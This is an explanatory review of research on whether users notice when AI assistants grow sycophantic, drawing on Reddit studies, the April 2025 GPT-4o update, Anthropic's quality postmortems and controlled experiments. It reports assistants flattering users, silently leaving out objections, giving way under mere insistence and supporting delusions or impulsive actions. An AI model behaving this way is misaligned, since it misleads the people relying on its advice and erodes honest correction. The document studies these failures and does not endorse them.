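# Whether users notice when an AI assistant stops challenging them

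## How an assistant comes to challenge its user less

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary written language. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations. The developer then trains the model further to be useful in conversation. People use these programs to write code and letters, and also to help them make decisions. In roughly 6% of the million Claude conversations sampled for Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked what they should do about a job, a partner, an illness or a debt.

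Advisers are useful partly because they raise objections. An AI assistant can come to object less while staying as fluent and pleasant as before, and the evidence is mixed on whether its user would notice.

A challenge, or pushback, is a response that disputes a user's claim, questions a premise, or raises a serious objection or alternative that the user left out. The pushback rate is the share of a user's claims or plans that the assistant challenges. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the evidence does not warrant it. Rigour is how carefully the assistant tests a claim, including by searching for anything that would refute it. Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the assistant's output, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong.

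Suppose a café owner tells an assistant that her takings have risen 30% since March and that the bakery opposite has been closed for building work since about then. She plans to sign a five-year lease on a second shop and asks for help with the plan. The assistant estimates the costs of the lease, the staff she will need and the cash she should hold back. It adds that the rise began when the bakery closed, so some of it may disappear when the bakery reopens, and that she should check last year's figures before she signs.

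Without the objection about the bakery, the reply would still cover the lease, staff and cash. It would be polite, every sentence would be true, and it would wish the user luck with her new shop. It would even look rigorous, because she would see the costings but not that an objection was missing.

Agreement alone does not make a reply sycophantic. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions: the user has given some cue, such as a belief or a preference; the reply moves towards it; and the move compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or due correction. To judge the third, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. In the café case, such an adviser would have mentioned the bakery. If the bakery had been open all along, the same agreeable reply would have been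 good help. A falling pushback rate is therefore not proof of sycophancy, since an honest adviser would also raise fewer objections as a user's plans improved.

### Flattery and omission

Users can see flattery in a reply, but an omission leaves no visible sign. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a separate way of endorsing the user, in which the reply leaves out relevant concerns or alternatives because raising them would be uncomfortable. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which examines the reasoning that models write out before answering, describes a similar one-sidedness, where models set out the merits of the favoured option and ignore the trade-offs.

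Researchers have mostly studied open sycophancy. Of the 70 papers that Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, 44 dealt with a model openly siding with a user's factual or logical error, and 16 with selective framing or omission that favours a user's opinion. They also asked 106 experts to rate descriptions of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). For behaviour concerning the user's opinions and claims, the experts rated subtle forms about as high as open ones (1.20 against 1.13). For behaviour concerning the user as a person, open praise and validation averaged 1.15, while deference through tone or withheld criticism averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The experts were given a one-sentence description of each behaviour, which makes their task easier than noticing an omission in a helpful reply when nobody has pointed it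 out.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting a share price, and recorded which way each person leaned before they chatted with an AI. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favoured the user's leaning, and across all tasks it gave 63% more arguments for the leaning than against it. The researchers could see this because they had thousands of transcripts from people who leaned both ways, but each participant saw only their own.

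*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) observes that human flattery often happens in front of others, in meetings or classrooms, where bystanders can judge it. A conversation with an assistant usually has no bystanders, so no one else is likely to raise a point the assistant leaves out.

### A model update

Developers change the model behind an assistant many times a year. They can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Either change can take effect from one day to the next. The user may see a new version number, but many updates are unannounced.

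*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's behaviour changed sharply between August and October 2025, while the model's name stayed the same. The researchers ran 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science. They scored each reply for good behaviour (pushback, calming, referral to outside help) and bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, support for the delusion). In August, GPT-5 accessed through OpenAI's API showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, through the same API, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar order of magnitude. The comparison rests on only 14 scenarios and an automated grader, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to noise. The API did not behave quite like the ChatGPT app.

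Updates can make an assistant challenge its user more or less. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship advice half as often as Opus 4.6. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. A single release can still be more sycophantic than the one before it, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was before the company withdrew it. What a user learns about how far to trust one release therefore may not apply to the next.

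### Training for approval or warmth

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People (or models that imitate their judgements) compare two replies to the same request, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more replies like the preferred one. If the judges favour agreement, the assistant learns to agree. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts considered this the primary cause.

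The most direct test so far conflicts with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three model families, using published copies of the models from each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The leading companies don't publish intermediate copies, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the assistants most people use.

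Researchers can also make an assistant challenge its user less just by training it to imitate warmer replies. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which the assistant's replies had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. On questions with checkable answers, the error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user's message also stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Three models fine-tuned the same way on cold, terse replies did about as well as before or better, so the warmth seems to be responsible rather than the fine-tuning itself.

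All of this happens before release, so the user gets the whole change at once, in an update. The user would see a friendlier assistant. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. Someone who checked the new version with a few sums and facts would therefore conclude that nothing had been lost.

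### Memory and personalisation

Many assistants keep notes on their users. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how this usually works. The system extracts short snippets from past conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's input. The notes build up over days and weeks. The user sees replies that take account of their job, their tastes and last month's plans, which most people would call an improvement.

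Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real use from 38 American students, about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this history. An online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in every conflict, and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't hint at fault. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 36% of the time. Adding a memory profile distilled from the student's conversations raised those rates by 45 and 33 percentage points, respectively. The rate for GPT 5.1, the newest model tested, did not change significantly.

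Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, got a more divided result. They attached invented user profiles to questions, put them to nine models, and had another model compare each personalised reply with a generic one. The effect depended on the assistant's role:

- In personal advice, the personalised reply was the more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, yet the readier to accept the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. It was warmer and it challenged more.
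- In moral judgements, personalisation added validation and hedging but had no consistent effect on where the models laid the blame.
- In debate, where the model had a position to defend, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 70% of pairs.

The two studies conflict on moral judgement, where both drew their cases from the same forum. They used different models, but the more likely reason is that their prompts differed. Kelley and Riedl added a profile without saying how to use it, whereas Jain and colleagues supplied theirs with a prompt that told the model to personalise. For Gemini and Claude, the students' full conversation histories, which came without that instruction, raised sycophancy by 12 and 2 points, far less than the short profiles did. The instruction to tailor replies may do more to remove objections than knowledge of the user does, but nobody has yet cleanly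 separated the two effects.

Kelley and Riedl, who worked with simulated users, point out that a real reader may mistake a warm, hedged reply for agreement even when a careful reader would find a challenge in it.

### Pressure within a conversation

The quickest way for an assistant to start challenging its user less is to give way in a disagreement, which takes minutes. The user disputes an answer, repeats the point, and perhaps gets annoyed, until the assistant agrees. The assistant should give way if the user has offered a new fact or a better argument, but doing so when the user has only insisted is sycophancy.

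*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), an early test, pressed models with one misleading follow-up after another. In one series, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, fell from 29% after the first follow-up to 5% after the seventh. Results for newer models are less uniform. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five that handle images as well as text. Grok 4.2 and Mistral Small 4 showed less sycophancy in their written reasoning under repeated pressure than under a single push, but the other three showed no such decrease. Most published tests are short, but *SPINE* (2026) runs for 25 turns and fits each new challenge to the model's last reply, which is closer to how a stubborn person argues.

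In real conversations where users sought guidance, Anthropic's automated grader found sycophancy in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. Some of that gap may be due to the subject, because relationship questions draw both more pushback and more sycophancy. In Kelley and Riedl's simulated debates, a model was more likely to have changed sides with each of ten rounds of rebuttal, and even more likely when the opponent argued from personal experience.

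This is the only one of the four routes that happens in front of the user, who can scroll up to the earlier answer. But the user sees the assistant coming to agree with them, which looks to them much like winning an argument.

### What there is to notice

A user might notice that the assistant has changed, that they rely on it more, or that their beliefs have shifted. They can notice one of these and miss the others, and each involves a different kind of evidence.

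The evidence for a change in the tool includes users' reports and the ways they test it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who compared one ChatGPT release with another, or who submitted plans they knew to be flawed to see whether it would object. Growing reliance is a change in the user's own behavior, so to establish it, researchers have to compare what people believe about their habits with what they do. Much of the relevant work predates chatbots, such as the studies of automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less than its failures warrant.

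People find it even harder to notice a shift in their own beliefs, because they would have to know what they would have thought otherwise. Conlon and Schwardmann could make that comparison because they knew each person's leaning before the chat and had a control group decide without any AI. Although the chatbot favoured each user's side, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they polled, 82% had predicted that it would drive those choices apart. A participant could therefore have recognised that the chatbot was slanted but been wrong about how the slant affected their decision.

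There are three views on whether users notice when an assistant stops challenging them, and whether noticing helps. The first is that they notice, and complain, test the assistant or go elsewhere. The second is that they mistake agreement for rigour, so the assistant that challenges them least seems fair and thorough. The third is that they may notice, but that this probably doesn't help much, because people can be swayed by an assistant even when they know it agrees too readily.

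## The case that users notice

People depend on what others tell them, but some of those others are ignorant or self-interested. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues called the mental mechanisms that protect listeners from bad information "epistemic vigilance". Their evolutionary argument is that if listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by misleading them, and listeners would lose out and eventually stop listening. People still listen to each other, so they must have some way of sorting good information from bad.

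According to the theory, listeners check both the source, by judging whether the speaker is competent and means well, and the content, by judging whether the claim fits what they already believe. Hugo Mercier, one of the six, took the argument further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which holds that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, and that they go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

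A flatterer should have trouble persuading listeners like these. Someone who praises every plan gives no information about any of them, and the listener has reason to question the motive. Suppose the assistant tells the café owner that her second shop is an excellent idea, and a week later says the same about a third shop that she herself doubts. Experience with over-eager salesmen would be enough to make her trust the assistant less, even if she knew nothing about language models.

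The theory is weaker when applied to an assistant that agrees with the user, because listeners check content for conflict with what they believe, and agreement produces none. They therefore have to rely mostly on checking the source, and a chatbot gives fewer clues to its motives than a salesman does.

### What Reddit users look for

Some users do notice when an AI assistant stops challenging them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in *LLM Sycophancy*, the published version of *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They searched for 73 related terms because many people don't know the word "sycophancy". They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people, all from the second half of 2025, and sorted the relevant ones by theme.

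The most obvious sign was praise. Users complained of replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Excellent" whatever the question and closed by offering to do more. Others noticed contradictions. One who had asked about dental care, cars and current events found that ChatGPT would give an answer and then reverse it the next time. Another noticed that ChatGPT told them they were right whenever they objected, though they knew they weren't always right. This user could see that the agreement was worthless without knowing the correct answer to any question, much as Sperber and colleagues describe people checking a source.

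Users also tested ChatGPT. Some gave it weak business ideas, and some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which sometimes criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Others asked one question in several tones to see whether the answer followed the tone. Some posed as another person, and when one of them played someone irrational, unstable and hostile, ChatGPT did not object. These tests may not be reliable measurements, but they show that the people who devised them had become suspicious.

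Many users who noticed then did something about it. Roughly 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions meant to make ChatGPT less agreeable. Some users moved to a competitor, some learned to skim past the compliments, and some stopped consulting an AI about personal matters. About 10% of discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% expressed serious concern, though these two figures come from word lists and are only approximate. Some of the people who valued the behaviour were going through trauma or isolation and wanted the support.

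### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users noticing a sycophantic assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal (a score used in training to favour some replies over others). The new signal was based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. The resulting model flattered people, validated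 their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those that it used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and the company compared their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. They seemed to like it.
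- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

OpenAI went with the users' ratings and launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it proactively. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

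This is strong evidence that users notice. Nobody had warned them about the change, and it had passed the company's own tests, yet the problem was clear within three days of the first users receiving it.

But the users in the A/B test had liked the same model. One explanation is that flattery pleases people at first but annoys them after many replies, while a thumbs-up records only the reaction to one reply. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback fits this. Another is that many people recognised the flattery only after others pointed it out. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues had been sure that a project would succeed, but lost that confidence when many other people realised that ChatGPT was a people-pleaser, and then gave up the project. OpenAI published nothing that would distinguish between the two explanations. If the second is correct, a person who never reads about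 AI online might not have noticed the flattery at all.

### Weeks of complaints at Anthropic

OpenAI confirmed its users' complaint within days, but Anthropic has twice taken weeks to confirm complaints from its users. The faults were not sycophancy, but they are good examples of silent degradation, in which a tool gets worse without any message or alarm.

In early August 2025, users began to report, correctly, that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug, introduced on 5 August, that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At first it affected 0.8% of them. The system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so a few people were affected repeatedly while most saw nothing wrong. If the errors had been spread at random, a person who sent 20 requests a day would have met one about every six days.

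Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic made the first bug much worse, and complaints spiked. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, it announced on its status page that it had found the root causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

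Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. The early reports were hard to tell from the normal variation in user complaints. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users have not reported.

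Much the same happened the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces the trouble to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It credited the fixes to users who sent in specific reports or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

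By then some customers had cancelled. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

So users twice detected a real decline that the developer's instruments had missed. But users can see when code fails to run or when an English answer contains Thai characters, which one of the 2025 bugs produced. Someone asking for advice gets no such visible sign when an assistant leaves out an objection.

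The change of 4 March also makes it harder to tell whether users notice. Anthropic told users about it in a dialog box and later added notices on how to reverse it. Some people complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the new setting. They may have preferred the faster answers, seen no difference, or not thought about it.

### Experiments on flattery and trust

Two experiments looked more closely at individuals. In the earlier one, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They could revise each answer after consulting a chatbot, which was required for the first question and optional for the other two. Half used the standard ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Of the 50 people given the standard version, 47 consulted and followed it on all three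 questions, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version.

Participants might have lost trust in the chatbot only because they learned it was wrong, so Carro showed the correct answers to only half of each group. In the sycophantic group, self-reported trust fell significantly among those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). Although this result counts against the idea that people spot sycophancy unaided, participants' comments support it. Of the participants who never saw the answers, 16 followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, and 15 of these reported that it was unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said explicitly that this was because it agreed with them.

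The way trust was measured partly explains why people followed a chatbot they thought unreliable. Because the chatbot always endorsed the user's first answer, someone who consulted it, disbelieved it and kept their own guess would count as having trusted it. The experiment probably understates how many people saw through the chatbot. But it also made the chatbot very easy to see through. Carro describes the agreement as highly exaggerated, and excluded sessions in which the chatbot slipped back into accuracy. Some participants attributed its behaviour to the prompt they had been told to enter.

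Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, used a subtler manipulation. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots began with a balanced view and moved towards the user's opinion, and two stayed balanced. Within each pair, one was warm and enthusiastic and the other neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

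| | Moved towards the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made a warm chatbot seem less genuine and a neutral one seem more genuine, and lower authenticity went with lower trust. One man of 24 compared the warm, agreeable chatbot to a "yes man". Whatever the tone, agreement also left people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which went with higher trust in the chatbot's competence. The interaction between tone and agreement is only modestly significant (p = 0.033), and the exact figures warrant caution.

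The experiment also measured noticing almost directly. To check that the manipulation had worked, Sun and Wang asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as the chatbot "appeared to adjust its opinions to match mine". Agreement averaged 4.58 out of 7 among participants whose chatbot had done so and 4.01 among those whose chatbot had instructions to stay balanced. The difference is statistically significant but small, given that only one group had talked to an assistant that abandoned its position. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), which summarizes the version the researchers later presented at a conference, adds that the shifting opinions were much less noticeable without the compliments.

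Users do seem to be vigilant in the way Sperber and Mercier describe, but mostly when an assistant sounds like a flatterer. An assistant that stops objecting but keeps an even tone gives them little to react to. One participant, a 26-year-old man, noticed that the chatbot agreed with him and concluded that he was making good points.

### Who complains, and about how large a change

The public episodes show that some users noticed, but not what share did. At the time of the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. If one in 100,000 had complained, the company would have received 5,000 complaints, and the other 99.999% might have noticed nothing. The Reddit study has the same limitation because it searched for posts about sycophancy. People who had mistaken agreement for good advice would have had no reason to write one.

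Users as a group can therefore catch a problem that most of them miss. This helps the developer, who needs only a few good reports to find a fault, and it helps other users if the developer then fixes the assistant for everyone. It does little for someone whose assistant has become more agreeable because of what it has stored about them, since no other user has the same assistant.

The changes that people caught were also large or abrupt. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days and made the model praise users lavishly. At Anthropic, complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback while the first bug affected under 1% of requests, but they stood out clearly once it affected many more. These cases don't show how users would respond to a decline of the same size spread over a year.

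### Complaints when nothing has changed

Users also report declines that haven't happened. In a viral post in April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", or secretly weakened. It said the model's accuracy on a test for made-up statements had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% within a week. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft then pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from thirty (Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one fabricated answer.

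Claude Code was faulty during some of those weeks, but Anthropic found that its API, which gives programmers direct access to the models, was unaffected. The complaints that month included both good and bad evidence.

An investigation doesn't always settle the matter either. In autumn 2025, users increasingly complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had deteriorated. OpenAI had a group of engineers investigate full time for a week. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported no single large fault. The engineers found some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also found that people were using Codex in more complicated ways. Users had complained that tasks were taking longer, but by the team's measurements response times had improved. The engineers had not found everything, however, so these findings don't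 show that the complaints were mostly a false alarm. Fitch, a developer, dates another fault to a release of 1 October and did not report it to OpenAI until the following January.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from votes on models that could not have changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and then pick the better answer, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. They kept only the 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Such votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison.

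The rise barely shrank when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, so harder questions probably don't explain most of it. It also appeared when they compared each voter's earlier and later votes, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been. The most likely reason is that people had grown used to better models. We can't tell from the votes whether people were applying a higher standard or spotting more flaws, and Arena's visitors, who are unusually interested in AI, may not be typical users. Even so, a company that relied on these votes would have concluded that nearly all of its unchanged models were getting worse.

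This considerably weakens the case from public complaints. Chen and colleagues observe that talk of decline has followed almost every widely used model. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which releases were worse. To show that users notice a loss of pushback, one would have to compare how often they complain when pushback has fallen with how often they complain when it hasn't. The episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic are all cases in which it had fallen.

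One kind of judgement did hold steady on Arena in 2024. When voters preferred one of the two answers, they chose the stronger model's about as often at the end of the period as at the start. People seem to compare two answers in front of them, such as two assistants' responses to the same plan, more consistently than they compare one answer with a standard in their heads. A user who feels that ChatGPT used to argue more is relying on such a standard. One of the Reddit users recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that the versions after May were agreeable. But OpenAI says the update it withdrew for sycophancy came out in April. The user may have meant the version that ran for most of that month, but that memory would still leave out the update OpenAI withdrew.

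## The case that users mistake agreement for rigour

Complaints about GPT-4o came only from people who had noticed something. To learn about people who noticed nothing, researchers have to assign each person a chatbot and ask everyone the same questions. Several teams have done this, and their results are less reassuring than the public episodes.

According to this view, users don't notice that an assistant has stopped challenging them because conversations get easier and their plans seem to hold up. They therefore have less reason to examine the assistant just as it becomes less useful. In the strong version, users take its agreement as a sign that it has tested their plans and found them sound. In a weaker version, they like the assistant better and don't think about rigour. The experiments support the weaker version better.

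### Missing it during the task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two programs, one that sorted people by income and one that sorted wines by quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each, such as training data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help.

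The students used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and a separate model with access to the solutions supplied both with a description of the student's misconception. One chatbot had instructions to go along with the misconception, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected it. When a question contained no misconception, the two gave about equally accurate answers, so students would encounter the difference only when they were wrong.

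Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from none. They followed both chatbots about equally often and brought mistaken ideas to both about equally often. But they over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot for 47% of their time with it, compared with 3% for the corrective one. One student suggested a mistaken fix, received irrelevant code that implemented it, and spent several turns trying to get the code to run.

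Before and after each task, students also rated twelve statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot shifted their confidence towards the truth and improved the beliefs that had been wrong, while the sycophantic one did neither. The number of statements that students rated on the correct side of zero did not differ significantly, so the effect was mostly on how sure they were.

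Yet the students rated the two chatbots about the same for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews afterwards, only seven of the 24 described anything like sycophancy. The other 17 (71%) missed it. Twelve of them had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and five had noticed something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations.

Some students blamed themselves. One thought the work had gone badly because their questions were uninformed, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Both are reasonable guesses for someone who sees only their own conversation.

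Knowing about sycophancy did not obviously help students notice it. Bo and colleagues list twelve students who described chatbots outside the experiment giving inconsistent answers to agree with users. Only four of them were among the seven students who noticed sycophancy during the experiment. This is sycophancy blindness, the failure to notice sycophancy in one's own conversation when an outside reader can see it in the transcript.

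With 24 participants, the 71% figure is rough, and the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. The sample was also too small to detect small differences in the ratings. Students did rate the corrective chatbot higher on three measures: how much it helped them consider alternative ideas, how much the program improved, and how engaged they felt. They had some sense that one task had gone better, but most did not connect this with how readily the chatbot agreed.

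They were also novices, and an expert would probably have recognised the bad advice sooner. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well. But within this fairly uniform group, neither familiarity with the subject nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who noticed. And people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well.

### Trust and approval

Larger experiments have measured how much people trust an assistant that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone who had described a dispute on a Reddit forum and whom readers there had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns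 discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Afterwards, they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In one of the other two experiments, half the participants were told that the reply came from a person. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but its agreement swayed them just as much.

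Some of this preference may have been reasonable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the comparison chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the chatbot must sometimes have condemned people who had done nothing wrong, and those people would have been right to trust it less. But people also preferred the flattering reply in the experiments with imagined disputes, which largely avoid this problem because the critical reply there agreed with the forum's verdict.

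Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a fairer comparison. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The "objective" persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The default persona had no special instructions. The other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain first ran all four through standard tests:

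| Persona | Accepted the user's framing | Correct on neutral knowledge questions | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 50% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The last two columns use different sets of questions, so they can't be compared. Within each column, the personas knew about the same amount but differed enormously in how often they ended up with the right answer after a user argued against it.

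Then 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a standard four-day working week, with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, they gave the objective persona 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective persona also scored lower than the default for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the default on any of these ratings. People therefore showed no less trust in a persona that ended up wrong on nine questions in ten under pressure than in the default.

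They had not seen it fail, though, because the accuracy figures come from automated tests, while the ratings come from conversations about policies on which there is no agreed right answer. Naveed and Fain therefore don't conclude that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. They also could not separate agreement from tone, and the objective persona may simply have sounded colder. Its independence also brought no obvious benefit in their second study, where 198 people revised emails after feedback from one of the personas. The final emails were about equally good whichever persona had commented.

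A developer who watched only these ratings would have seen no sign that the model had become strongly sycophantic, and would have seen a reason not to make it more objective.

### Which chatbot seems impartial

People can trust an assistant more because it is kind, without thinking it more rigorous. Perceived objectivity, or how impartial users judge the assistant to be, is therefore a closer measure than trust of whether they mistake agreement for rigour.

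*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest result. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments, in which about 3,300 people had short conversations with a chatbot, most of them about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Some chatbots were told to validate the participant's views and others to question them. Participants tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

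Participants had some reason to see the questioning chatbots as biased, since those chatbots were there to dispute whatever the participant believed. Their mistake was failing to see bias in the validating chatbots too. Research on news coverage has found a similar asymmetry. In 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre, and each group thought it was biased against their side. People seem to judge bias relative to their own position, so a source that shares that position appears unbiased.

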